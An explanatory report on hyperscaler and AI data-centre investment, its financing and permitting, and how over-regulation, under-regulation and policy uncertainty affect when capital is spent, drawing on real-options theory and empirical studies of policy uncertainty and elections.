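# Too much or too little AI regulation: how each could affect AI investment, and how policy uncertainty changes where capital goes

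## What AI investment pays for and where government touches it

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips that need a lot of electricity and cooling. Building them is one of the largest investment programmes in history. *After the AI Crash*, a Vanderbilt University policy paper (Ramzanali, 2026), estimates that the big US cloud companies' 2026 spending is on course to take a larger share of the American economy than the Apollo programme or the interstate highways did at their peaks.

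Much of this money goes into assets that take years to pay back, so investors care about what governments will allow later. Governments might restrict AI or data centers so tightly or suddenly that worthwhile projects never happen. They might also do too little, and an accident, a financial collapse or a public revolt could then hurt investment more than rules would have. Either way, nobody knows which rules will apply when a project started now opens.

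### What the money buys

Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. In an AI data centre, chips take the biggest share, and the land and buildings that neighbours see and argue about take less. Alphabet, Google's parent, told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking gear, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35% went to the data centres themselves, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the industry's spending. Microsoft spent an even larger share on short-lived assets, mainly processors, which made up about three quarters of its capex in the quarter, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai.

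Model training, the long computation that produces a model, is not listed separately in these figures. A lab that rents chips for a training run records the rent as an operating cost, while the cloud company that bought the chips records the purchase as capital expenditure. Adding the two would count the same chips twice.

The four largest spenders are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, the main hyperscalers (the largest cloud computing companies). They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's tally. The quarterly Microsoft figures below come from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

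| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 ($bn) | 2026 guidance, January ($bn) | 2026 guidance, October ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 140+ (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210.2 | 640+ | 720–740 |

According to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, the full-year figure is nearly three times the level of two years earlier. All such totals depend on how leases are counted and include some spending that isn't on AI. Fitzgerald counts finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Amazon's finance chief gave a cash figure of $75.9 billion for the quarter, according to 陆 (2026), in *盘后股价下跌超7%，亚马逊高额资本支出“吓坏”华尔街*. Using that figure lowers the four-company total to about $207 billion. Amazon's $220 billion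 also covers robots and satellites, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, and its cloud division accounted for about two thirds of the company's third-quarter capex.

The companies have so far not given investors figures for their 2027 spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly". The investment bank Jefferies put the market consensus for the four at $1.04 trillion in early November, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026), although its strategist Christopher Wood thinks the spending race may peak in 2026 or at least pause. On 1 December the rating agency Moody's forecast more than $1 trillion for the same four plus Oracle and CoreWeave, according to 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026). The research firm TrendForce forecasts over $1.5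 trillion for the five US hyperscalers and four Chinese companies combined, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

These forecasts change for reasons that have little to do with regulation or demand. Microsoft cut its 2026 guidance by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering data centre capacity. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that by mid-November analysts were trimming their forecasts while companies that rent out chips had customers queuing for years ahead. A lower capex figure therefore can't be attributed to policy without first ruling out late deliveries.

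### Who spends it and who lends it

Hyperscalers build for themselves and rent capacity to others. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are smaller companies that rent out AI computing capacity and rely heavily on borrowing. Developers find sites, secure power and put up buildings, then lease them to hyperscalers or neoclouds. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the models and mostly rent their computing capacity. These roles overlap. For example, Amazon (2026) listed OpenAI and Meta among the customers that had just signed new agreements with its cloud division.

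For years the hyperscalers could pay for construction out of profits, but that is getting hard. Moody's expects the six companies it tracks to spend $800 billion in 2026, compared with $644 billion of cash flow after dividends in the year to June. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capex, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over twelve months. Alphabet's capex was 121% of its operating cash flow in the third quarter, and the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). The four hyperscalers together still had about $62 billion of free cash flow over the year, down 70%.

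The rest comes from bond buyers, banks and private credit funds. Private credit funds lend outside the banking system on behalf of insurers, pension funds and other investors. Ramzanali describes two other ways to raise money. A special-purpose vehicle is a separate company that owns a project and borrows against it, which can keep the debt off the technology company's books. In circular equity financing, a chipmaker or cloud company buys a stake in an AI lab, and the lab spends the money on that company's products.

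Outside investors can provide most of the money for a technology company's AI infrastructure, as Meta's projects in Louisiana and Texas show. Meta has committed to fund 20% of an expected $41 billion and will pay rent on the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Other investors will have to provide the remaining $33 billion or so, which will not appear in Meta's reported capex. Moody's counts about $770 billion of adjusted debt at the five hyperscalers and another $2.8 trillion of spending commitments, most of which are not included in that debt figure. The commitments include $1 trillion of data centre leases that have not begun. The rating agency S&P Global suspects that AI-linked liabilities are larger than anyone outside the companies knows, though its lead analyst saw no need to change ratings (Jones, 2026, *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*).

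### One data centre, from site search to operation

A developer planning a campus of one gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts, in a US county typically goes through roughly the following steps, though states differ and companies run several steps at once.

The developer looks for land near a high-voltage line, with fibre-optic cable and usually water within reach. It usually pays the owner for an option to buy the land later at an agreed price. The option costs a small fraction of what the land does and needs no public approval, so a developer that changes its mind loses little. Because these early steps are cheap, counts of "planned" data centres are uncertain. Ramzanali cites more than 3,000 planned or under construction in the United States. 财联社's *蓝潮”拖累AI基建扩张速度？* (2026) reports that the technology analyst Dan Ives uses a figure of 800 to 1,000 planned. The counts probably differ partly because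 some include more speculative sites than others.

The developer next needs power, and getting it often determines the project's schedule. The developer asks the local utility for a connection. The utility studies whether its lines and power plants can handle the load and what upgrades it would need, and asks for deposits during this process. State utility commissions rule on rates and contract terms for very large customers, and often on new lines and plants. A developer that prefers to run its own gas turbines needs an air-quality permit, usually from a state agency.

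The county or city decides whether the land may hold a data centre. Where existing zoning does not allow one, the developer needs a rezoning or a special permit, and local officials normally hold a public hearing before they vote. Opponents can stop a project most easily at this stage, and a moratorium, a temporary halt to new approvals or construction, has the most effect here. A project that already has its permits may be exempt through grandfathering, which protects whatever was begun or approved before a new rule took effect. Up to this point the developer has paid for studies, lawyers and deposits, a substantial sum but small next to the final cost.

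A developer's commitments rise sharply once it has secured power and zoning. It signs a tenant, often for ten years or more, and lenders advance construction money on the strength of that lease. It orders transformers and switchgear, whose makers have long queues and want payment up front, and contractors start pouring concrete. The project still needs building permits, inspections and a certificate of occupancy, but these are mostly technical checks, and officials have much less room to refuse them. The chips arrive last, as close as possible to the day the power comes on. Once the site is running, public bodies still set its electricity rates and enforce its emission limits.

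Companies usually sign contracts well before they pay, and no single date marks when spending becomes irreversible. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that had not started and other obligations. That is more than five times its 2026 capex, and the commitments run past 2031, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. The total does not show how much Alphabet could cancel, or at what price, but a rule adopted in 2027 will affect a lot of spending that the company committed to in 2026 or earlier.

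How much a company can recover also depends on the asset. A concrete shell can't be moved. Servers can, but they lose value quickly, so the timing of a dispute matters a great deal. Suppose a $10 billion project follows Alphabet's split, with $6.5 billion in servers that last six years. If the servers sit for a year in a finished building without power, the company loses about $1.1 billion of their useful life. It loses almost none of that if the delay comes before the servers are delivered. A hyperscaler with dozens of sites can send idle servers elsewhere, but a neocloud with one site probably can't, and it still has to make its interest payments.

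### Four kinds of government action

A rough formula helps to show what each kind of action changes. The value of a project today is

V = Σ (Rₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ − K

where the sum runs from the year the site opens until its equipment wears out. R is yearly revenue, C is yearly running cost (electricity above all), r is the return that lenders and shareholders demand, and K is the cost of building and equipping the site, in today's money.

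*Building and power approvals* mainly affect when a project opens, or whether it opens at all. They also affect C through electricity rates, and K when a utility makes the developer pay for grid upgrades. Blocking a project hurts its developer but can help the industry as a whole, because scarcity makes existing sites more valuable. Ives argued in November that if the United States cancelled 30% of its planned data centres, any company with capacity already running would be worth far more, and he expected the hyperscalers to gain hugely.

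*Rules on AI models* include testing before release, liability for harm and limits on who may use a model. They affect R. The AI lab is affected first, because it may have to delay or withdraw a product. The owner of the building is better protected because the same chips can run another company's model, but it still suffers if the lab stops paying rent or the rules reduce overall demand for AI.

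*Trade controls on chips* include tariffs, which raise K for importers, and export controls, which determine which countries and companies may buy the chips. A data centre outside the United States that depends on American chips may be impossible to build without an export licence. If the licence is refused, the chipmaker loses the sale unless a domestic buyer is waiting for the same chips.

*Financial oversight* means bank capital rules, supervision of insurers and private credit, and disclosure of debts and leases. It affects r and how much of K outsiders will fund. Neoclouds and developers are the most exposed because they borrow the most relative to their size.

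Some government penalties fall outside all four. They don't regulate data centre construction, but they reduce the cash that pays for it. Meta's third-quarter profit was almost 50% below investors' expectations after an $18 billion legal settlement with nearly all US states, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Alphabet named a European Commission fine among the reasons its free cash flow was negative.

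### Too much, too little, and not knowing

*Regulatory overreaction* is a restriction that causes greater losses than the harm officials could reasonably expect it to prevent, given what they knew when they adopted it. Those losses include delay and the public value of projects that never happen. People usually apply the term to rules they dislike, but this definition makes it testable. Governments often adopt such restrictions quickly after an accident or a public backlash, so haste is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove overreaction. *Under-regulation* is oversight too weak to prevent harms that would exceed the losses from the missing rules. To show it, a critic has to name an available rule that would have prevented more harm than it caused.

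On these definitions, a fall in investment counts as a cost, though only in part if the money moves to another state, and does not by itself prove overreaction. A serious accident can be likely enough to be worth preventing and still not happen for a long time, so a year without one does not prove that oversight is adequate.

It is hard to judge whether a rule is worth its cost when the probabilities are uncertain. If a rule costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point, it prevents $1 billion of expected harm and is over-regulation. If it lowers the chance by three points, it prevents $3 billion, and leaving it out would be under-regulation. Nobody can estimate such chances to within two points for a technology this new, so careful, well-informed people can disagree about the same rule. A government can also over-regulate and under-regulate at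 the same time, for instance by halting all data center construction over noise that a decibel limit would have fixed, while no agency examines the AI models that the data centers run.

*Policy uncertainty* means not knowing which rules will apply, when, or how officials will enforce them. It is separate from how strict the rules are. A rule that will certainly cost a project $300 million has the same expected cost as an even chance of paying nothing or $600 million. But when the cost is uncertain, the developer cannot price its lease, a cautious lender may assume the $600 million, and everyone has a reason to delay until the answer is known (the option to wait).

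Democrats won widely in the November 2026 elections, and Herrera (2026), in *After the midterms, Big Tech's AI data center problem*, expected the result to upend politics in data centre strongholds such as Texas. Gina Hinojosa, the Texas governor-elect, said that she did not want to stop construction permanently and wanted terms that were fairer to companies and the public. Her win did not by itself change any rule, but it widened the range of rules that a Texas project opening in 2028 might face, and it probably also raised the average strictness that investors expected. Political news tends to have both effects, so when a developer shelves a project afterwards, it is hard to tell whether the reason was the tougher terms or uncertainty about them.

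## When uncertain rules make it worth waiting, and when they make it worth hurrying

Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build and equip. Its future profits will be worth 130 if the government adopts mild rules and 80 if it adopts strict ones. The company thinks mild rules are 70% likely and expects to know within a year. If it builds now, it can expect profits worth 115, a gain of 15. If it waits, it can build only if the rules turn out mild, which gives it a 70% chance of gaining 30 a year later. At a 10% discount rate, that is worth 0.7 × 30 / 1.1 = 19.1 today. So the company does better to wait, even though building now would be profitable on average.

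The uncertainty alone causes this delay. If the value were certain to be 115, the average would be the same, but waiting a year would only shrink the gain from 15 to 13.6, so the company would build at once. The company doesn't have to be averse to risk to wait when the value is uncertain, because the calculation gives a loss of 20 the same weight as a gain of 20.

### Why only possible bad news gives a reason to wait

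By waiting, the company avoids a 30% chance of losing 20, an expected loss of 6. Waiting costs it 1.9, because a successful project pays off a year later. Bernanke turned this comparison into a general rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980, published in a journal in 1983). A company should commit to an irreversible project only if the cost of delay is greater than the chance that the project will prove a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake.

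The case for waiting depends much more on how bad the strict outcome could be than on how good the mild one could be. Economists call this the bad news principle. A company that has already built benefits from good news at least as much as one that held back, so the chance of good news is no reason to wait. In the example, raising the value under mild rules from 130 to 200 makes the company build at once, since a year's delay would then cost it 6.4. If strict rules left the data centre worth 95, the company would risk losing only 5, which is too little to justify a year's delay. If they left it worth more than 100, the company would build under either set of rules and would learn nothing useful by waiting. Uncertainty about a moderate rule therefore isn't enough to stall a project. The rule has to be strict enough that the owner would regret having built.

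But even a small chance of such a rule can make waiting worthwhile. The company in the example prefers to wait once strict rules are more than 12% likely. At 13%, it waits even though the project is worth 23.5 on average. It would immediately build a project with a certain gain of only 1. For this reason, Bernanke warned that a project's average value is an unreliable guide to when to start it.

Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, the standard textbook on the subject, compare an investment opportunity to a financial option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a set price. A developer that has a site, power and permits holds the right to build a data centre for 100. Building uses up that right, which was worth 19.1, so the full cost is 119.1, more than the data centre's average value of 115.

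The argument applies only to investments that a company can postpone but cannot undo. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) found both features in most investment spending. Data centres only partly fit, since the owner can move or sell the servers. If the company could get back 94 or more of its 100 after strict rules arrived, it would build now. How much it gets back depends on how many others are selling. Bernanke noted that second-hand markets help little when everyone agrees on what counts as bad news, because resale prices fall along with everything else. A hyperscaler can move its servers out of a county that tightens its rules, but if Congress tightened them for the whole country, other owners would also be trying to move or sell theirs.

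Waiting is also worthwhile only if the company will learn the rules soon. If that took three years, waiting would be worth 15.8, barely more than building now. If it took four, waiting would be worth 14.3, and the company would build. Bernanke concluded that uncertainty with no prospect of an early answer doesn't affect timing. A county vote next spring is more likely to stall a project than a general worry that Congress will regulate AI some day. The general worry lowers the project's value, but the company has no date to wait for.

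Investors may hold back even when every option is profitable. Bernanke imagined an energy-importing country whose suppliers have just formed a cartel. Investors can buy machines that use a lot of energy, which pay best if the cartel collapses, or machines that save energy, which pay best if it lasts. Both always earn something and idle money earns nothing, yet investors may buy neither until they can tell whether the cartel will survive. Then they invest everything they saved while waiting at once. A developer choosing between a grid connection and its own gas turbines has a similar problem if new rules could make either one the wrong choice.

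*Wait-and-See* (Stokey, 2013) finds the same pause and burst when a firm knows that a tax will change but doesn't know the new rate. The firm saves up cash and projects until the announcement, then builds, and it builds more if the new rate is low. The pause is short when the possible rates are close together, and if the change is far off, the firm keeps investing for a while before it pauses. Most of the investment missing in the year before a policy decision may therefore only be postponed, so counting it all as lost would overstate the damage.

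### How distrust of a policy acts like a tax

In the example the company learns the answer and the matter is closed. Many policies never settle like that, because the next government can undo them. Rodrik (1989), in *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, studied governments that had just introduced business-friendly reforms and wanted investors to respond. An investor who moves money in pays a cost to enter, and pays another to leave if the reform collapses. To make up for the risk of collapse, the investment has to earn an extra yearly return of

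extra return = π × S

where π is the chance in any year that the government reverses the reform, and S is the combined cost of entering and leaving, as a share of the capital invested. Rodrik thought 0.75 a realistic figure for S, given how specialised most machinery is. A 10% yearly chance of reversal then requires an extra 7.5 percentage points of return every year, and a 20% chance requires 15. Rodrik compared this to a heavy tax on investment.

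A reform that would be good if it lasted can do harm if investors doubt that it will. Suppose a reform replaces a worse policy that everyone expected to stay, and raises investors' returns by 10 percentage points. With the same S, investors gain only if they put the yearly chance of the reform collapsing below 13.3%. An administration that loosens rules for data centres through orders its successor can cancel may therefore get less investment than it hopes for. Rodrik added that this doubt can be self-fulfilling, because a reform that investors avoid has few results to show and becomes easier to abandon.

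These figures don't isolate the effect of uncertainty, because a higher π in Rodrik's formula makes the future both less predictable and worse on average. The 7.5 points are the investor's expected yearly loss from reversal, so an investor who knew for certain that the policy would cost 7.5 points a year would demand the same compensation. The data centre example does isolate uncertainty, since only the spread changes and the average stays at 115. The effect there is a good deal smaller, with the option to wait adding 4.1 to the value of a project that costs 100.

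### When delay costs too much

The decision to wait is easy to reverse. Each row below changes one assumption in the original example.

| Assumption | Gain from building now | Gain from waiting | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 15 | 19.1 | Wait |
| Value is a certain 115 | 15 | 13.6 | Build |
| Company learns the rules only after four years | 15 | 14.3 | Build |
| A year's delay takes 10 off the project's value | 15 | 12.7 | Build |
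| A rival has a 30% chance of taking the opportunity | 15 | 13.4 | Build |
| New rules exempt projects already begun | 30 | 19.1 | Build |

A company that waits may lose a tenant, a place in the queue for transformers or a year of high rents. In the example, the company builds now if waiting would lose it more than about 6.4. That is a small loss in a market where customers are queuing for computing capacity.

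Competition also makes waiting less attractive. The firm in Stokey's model can wait because nobody else can take its projects. She notes that if several investors could use the same opportunity, they would race to be first and nobody would delay. The company in the example builds now if it sees more than about a 21% chance of losing the opportunity while it waits. A developer with a signed option on a site can wait without losing the site to a rival, but it could still lose the AI lab that wants to rent the building, or the spare capacity on the local grid.

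Competition doesn't always shorten the wait, though. *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags* (Sødal, 2001) cites John Leahy's result that in markets with many independent firms, each usually does best by following the same entry rule as a firm that ignores its rivals. Rivals make waiting less valuable, but they also add capacity in good times, which holds down an early entrant's profits. In bad times, the early entrant still takes the full loss. The race to be first matters most where a few large companies compete for a few scarce things, which is closer to the hyperscalers' position.

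Long construction times also weaken the case for waiting. A company that waits for a strong market before starting a long project may miss the strong years altogether. If it starts now and the market is weak when the site is ready, it can leave the site idle and limit its losses. In 1996 the economists Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange argued that with long construction times, uncertainty could make firms invest sooner than they would if they knew the future. Sødal found an error in their calculations and redid them for a firm that pays 1 to enter a market and 1 a year to operate. With no uncertainty, the firm enters once the price reaches 1.025. If prices typically swing by about 20% a year and the firm can open immediately, it waits until the price reaches 1.405. With the same price swings but six years of construction, it enters at 1.145.

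A six-year lag removes about two thirds of the extra margin that uncertainty would otherwise require. The firm still doesn't hurry, because the entry price stayed above 1.025 at every level of uncertainty that Sødal tried. With fairly modest price swings, it fell below that only when the lag was more than 12 years. Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, came nearer to the original claim by modelling a firm like an electric utility, which incurs a cost whenever it can't meet demand. Uncertainty made the utility postpone new plants when the lag was one year, but build slightly earlier and smaller when the lag was eight years. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, reworked the 1996 model to solve it exactly, and found that with a long enough lag, more uncertainty first raises investment and then lowers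 it.

These models describe prices or demand that drift continuously, so they don't fit well with a law that passes or fails on a given day. They still suggest that investment in a data centre that takes about three years to build should be less sensitive to uncertainty than investment in one that takes a month. On Sødal's figures, three years is probably too short for construction time alone to make companies hurry.

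### When an early start brings protection

Grandfathering changes the decision more than anything else in the table. With it, the company that builds now gets 130 whatever the government decides, a gain of 30. Bad news can no longer hurt it, so by Bernanke's rule it has no reason to wait. It also has a strong reason to hurry, because any strict rules will apply only to companies that waited.

Even if the company sees only a 30% chance that the government will honour the exemption, building now is worth 19.5, slightly more than waiting. If the exemption were certain, the company would pay up to 10.9 to start this year instead of next, for example in overtime or premium prices for equipment.

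Some projects will then start too early. Suppose equipment prices are falling, so the same data centre would cost 95 next year. If mild rules were guaranteed, the company would wait, because a gain of 35 next year is worth 31.8 today and building now brings only 30. If strict rules are 30% likely and early projects are exempt, waiting is worth only 22.3, so the company builds now at the higher price. The threat of regulation raises investment this year, but it wastes money and leaves one project fewer next year.

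Early starters could do even better if strict rules made data centres scarce, the effect Dan Ives described. If scarcity raised the value of an exempt data centre from 130 to 150, its owner would hope for strict rules.

Tax incentives can produce a similar rush. In *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, Hassett and Metcalf (1994) noted that prices move all the time, while tax rates tend to stay the same for years and then change in large jumps. They found that price uncertainty slows investment but tax uncertainty can speed it up. Suppose a project gains 5 without a tax credit and 15 with one, and the credit is equally likely to be available or not next year. Waiting is worth 9.1, which is the average gain of 10 discounted for the delay. A company that can claim the credit today builds now, because it would gain 15 and the credit might be gone next year, while a company that can't claim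 it would gain only 5 now and so waits.

In both cases the company locks in its terms when it commits. A credit paid up front is safe from later repeal, and an exempt building permit is safe from a later moratorium. Committing early doesn't protect a company from a yearly tax on electricity use, because the tax applies to old and new sites alike, so a company that fears such a tax has the usual reason to wait.

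Companies can also commit a little at a time. Suppose the developer spends 5 now on the site, studies and deposits, and can put off the other 95 until it knows the rules, without delaying the opening. It gains 30 if the rules are mild and loses 5 if they are strict, an average gain of 19.5. That is better than building outright and slightly better than waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) similarly finds that for companies adopting AI software, a small trial is better than waiting whenever what they expect to learn is worth more than the trial costs.

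Sometimes a company can learn what it needs to know only by spending money. Crouzet and Eberly give the example of a drug company that has to run trials to learn whether a drug works, and they show that uncertainty can raise investment in such cases. Similarly, a developer often has to apply to find out whether a county will approve its site, but it can learn how Congress votes without spending anything. Uncertainty about local approval may therefore lead to more applications, while uncertainty about federal law gives developers no similar incentive to spend.

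### Are hyperscalers starting early because of politics?

In the July 2026 podcast *Data Centers’ Political Battle*, Morgan Stanley's head of public policy research suggested that local opposition and uncertainty before the 2028 presidential election "may actually be encouraging hyperscalers to begin projects earlier" (Salvatore, 2026). She attributed the idea to the bank's credit strategists, who had described it as one potential scenario.

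Opposition was growing. Developers had cancelled or delayed an estimated $156 billion of projects in 2025, and almost as much again in the first quarter of 2026. Morgan Stanley still expected about $870 billion of AI capex for the year, including spending by neoclouds, and thought the total was more likely to exceed that than fall short. Salvatore expected most projects to go ahead, but with longer delays, higher costs and more conditions.

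She gave other reasons for the high spending. Computing capacity was scarce, demand was rising, and a project could take three years or more from groundbreaking to opening. These conditions make delay expensive, so they would lead companies to build early even if politics were predictable. In the example, when a year's delay takes 10 off the project's value, building now beats waiting by 2.3. If the value were certain to be 115, building now would win by 10.5. The company builds now in both cases, but uncertainty reduces the advantage of doing so. High spending during a political fight may only mean that delay would cost companies more than the option to wait is worth.

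Politics can speed up investment only if companies expect to get better terms by starting now. That is plausible for zoning and moratoriums, where a project that already has its permits is often safe. It is much less plausible for electricity rates, emission limits or rules on AI models, which can change after a site opens. The date of the next presidential election doesn't by itself give companies a reason to hurry either. A data centre started in July 2026 that takes three years to build will open in mid-2029, months after the next president takes office. It would still be under construction when any new federal rules arrived, so starting early would help its owner only if those rules exempted unfinished projects.

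Even if Morgan Stanley's strategists are right, politics can explain only part of the spending. To qualify for an exemption, a company typically needs permits, and perhaps foundations in the ground. It doesn't need chips, which arrive last and account for most of the cost. Companies trying to get ahead of new rules would first spend more on land, power deposits and construction, but would have little reason to buy servers sooner. A jump in total capex in 2026, most of it for servers, is better evidence of demand for computing than of fear of regulation.

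Permit records would be a better test. If companies are hurrying because of politics, applications should rise shortly before new restrictions take effect and drop afterwards, and the pattern should be strongest in places that exempt projects that start early. Salvatore did not make this comparison.

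## How much investment falls when policy is uncertain

In theory, uncertain rules can delay investment or speed it up. Economists who have measured the effect mostly find that companies invest less, usually by 2% to 9%. Their estimates come from ordinary companies in past decades. Policy also tends to be most uncertain in bad times, when companies would cut investment anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the uncertainty caused.

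### Measuring uncertainty by counting newspaper articles

Policy uncertainty can't be observed directly, so many studies use an index of it from Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*. The index tracks how often ten large US newspapers publish articles that contain "uncertain" or "uncertainty", "economic" or "economy", and a policy term such as "Congress", "regulation" or "White House". Baker, Bloom and Davis divided each paper's monthly count of these articles by its total number of articles, put the ten papers on a common scale and averaged them. They set the average for 1985 to 2009 at 100, so a reading of 200 means such articles are roughly twice as common as they were in those years.

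Counting words can easily give wrong results, so students read 12,000 articles and judged whether each one discussed uncertainty about economic policy. The index based on their judgements had a quarterly correlation of 0.86 with the computer's index. Left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers also gave very similar results. Political drama alone doesn't raise the index much. Newspapers ran more than 8,000 articles about the federal government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996, but only about 1% of them mentioned both the economy and uncertainty.

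The index covers the whole country and every kind of economic policy, so a dispute over data centres in a few counties would hardly change it. Baker and colleagues also made narrower indexes, on subjects such as health care and financial regulation, by counting only articles that also contained words related to the subject.

### What US companies did

Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, compared US companies' investment with an earlier version of the index, which also included expiring tax provisions and disagreement among economic forecasters. Their sample covered 10,278 companies from 1987 to 2013, according to Szudejko (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment (Digest Summary)*. When the index doubled, companies' quarterly investment rates fell by about 8.7% on average, so a company that would have invested $100 million in a quarter invested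 about $91 million.

The drop was larger at companies whose investments were hard to undo, as the theory of waiting predicts, and at companies that depended on government spending. Bonaime, Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Does Policy Uncertainty Affect Mergers and Acquisitions?*, found that companies also made fewer takeovers when policy was more uncertain, especially takeovers that were hard to reverse. Uncertainty about regulation had some of the strongest effects.

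Investment recovers, but slowly. In Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017), Gulen explained that the negative effect on investment grew for four or five quarters and could last for eight. Once the uncertainty ended, companies spent two to three years investing more to catch up. So they had postponed some of the missing investment rather than cancelled it, though these figures don't show how much they eventually made up.

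### Separating uncertainty from bad times

During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the index nearly tripled and capital investment fell by 32%. Gulen and Ion's estimates imply that policy uncertainty accounted for roughly a third of that fall. But banks were failing and companies were losing customers at the same time, and the crisis caused much of the political argument newspapers reported. An index that rises whenever the economy is in trouble will predict low investment even if uncertainty does no harm.

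To address this, Gulen and Ion added other measures of general economic uncertainty to their calculations. The link to investment remained, as the journal's editor noted (Karolyi, in *A New Look at the Financial Consequences of Economic Policy Uncertainty*), but the added measures may not capture everything else that was going wrong. All US companies face the same value of the index in a given quarter, so the study can't compare them with similar companies under calmer policy. The stronger response of companies with irreversible investments is good supporting evidence, but not decisive, since recessions may also hit such companies harder.

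Baker and colleagues tested whether companies likely to get more of their revenue from the federal government cut investment more when their policy uncertainty index rose. They compared companies within the same quarter, so a recession that hurt all companies equally would not affect the result. The index rose 135% between 2006 and 2012. For a company that makes a quarter of its sales to the government, their estimates imply that a rise this large lowers the quarterly investment rate by 0.68 percentage points, about a sixth of the median rate of 4.2%.

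A government supplier might also cut investment because it expects fewer orders. The paper therefore controls for forecasts of government purchases, and the result hardly changes. It also checks sales, which should fall quickly if demand is the problem and more slowly if companies are only postponing investment. Sales at exposed companies fell too, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so this check is fairly weak.

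Government contracts matter less to AI companies than permits and rules do, so the narrower indexes are more relevant to them. Health care companies invested considerably less when uncertainty about health policy rose, and financial companies invested slightly less when uncertainty about financial regulation rose. Defence companies showed no such response to uncertainty about national security.

For the economy as a whole, a rise in the index as large as the one from 2005–2006 to 2011–2012 preceded a fall of about 6% in total investment and 1.1% in industrial production. When Baker and colleagues added a survey of consumer confidence, the estimated effect on industrial production shrank by a third to a half, depending on how they set up the calculation. They accept that the index may partly reflect bad news in general, but they think their comparisons between companies make it unlikely that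 it reflects only that.

A study of climate policy gives another reason to doubt that weak demand explains everything. Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues (2026) looked at changes in climate policy uncertainty that were plausibly unrelated to the state of the economy. Output fell after uncertainty rose. Weak demand usually lowers prices, but commodity and consumer prices went up, as they do when production becomes harder or more expensive. Companies more exposed to climate policy also made larger cuts to investment and research.

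### Election years

Elections offer a cleaner test of how policy uncertainty affects investment than newspaper articles do, because a recession can't change the date of a US presidential election. Countries also vote in different years, so researchers can compare companies facing an election with companies in countries that aren't holding one.

In *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles*, Julio and Yook (2012) found that companies invested 4.8% less in national election years than in other years, after allowing for economic conditions and growth opportunities. The fall was larger in politically sensitive industries and around close elections, as one would expect if uncertainty were the cause. The study covered listed companies in 48 countries from 1980 to 2005, according to the Cato Institute (2011). In an earlier version of the paper, Julio and Yook reported that companies'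 cash holdings rose 5.4% in the year before an election.

Investment also fell more in countries with parliamentary systems, where governments can often choose the election date. Governments probably prefer to hold elections in good times, which would make the measured fall too small, but early elections also follow when a government collapses in a crisis, which could have the opposite effect.

The effect of uncertainty is harder to separate from the fear of worse policy. Investment fell more when investors saw the sitting government as friendly to markets. An election can then do little to improve policy for companies and may make it much worse, so companies have reason to invest less even if waiting has no extra value. The 4.8% fall therefore probably combines both effects.

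The newspaper index suggests the same thing. It is 13% higher than usual in the month of a national election and the month before, according to *Elections, Political Polarization, and Economic Uncertainty* (Baker, Baksy and colleagues, 2020). If a doubling of the index lowers investment by 8.7%, a 13% rise should lower it by only about 1.5%, and only briefly. Either newspapers miss much of what companies worry about before an election, or something besides uncertainty is holding investment back.

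How much investment falls also depends on the type of election. *Political regimes, investment and electoral uncertainty* estimates that fixed investment falls by up to 2.3% in presidential election years and 4.43% when voters choose a president and a legislature together. The US midterms of November 2026 fit neither group because they elected members of Congress but not a president.

Companies that can invest elsewhere may react more strongly. *Policy Uncertainty, Irreversibility, and Cross-Border Flows of Capital* (Julio and Yook, 2013) found that before elections in the host country, US companies' investment in their foreign affiliates fell more than domestic investment did, particularly in countries that often reverse their policies. If the companies moved that money to another country, the host country lost more investment than the world did. A hyperscaler could similarly move planned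 investment from one state to another.

### A tariff threat that went away

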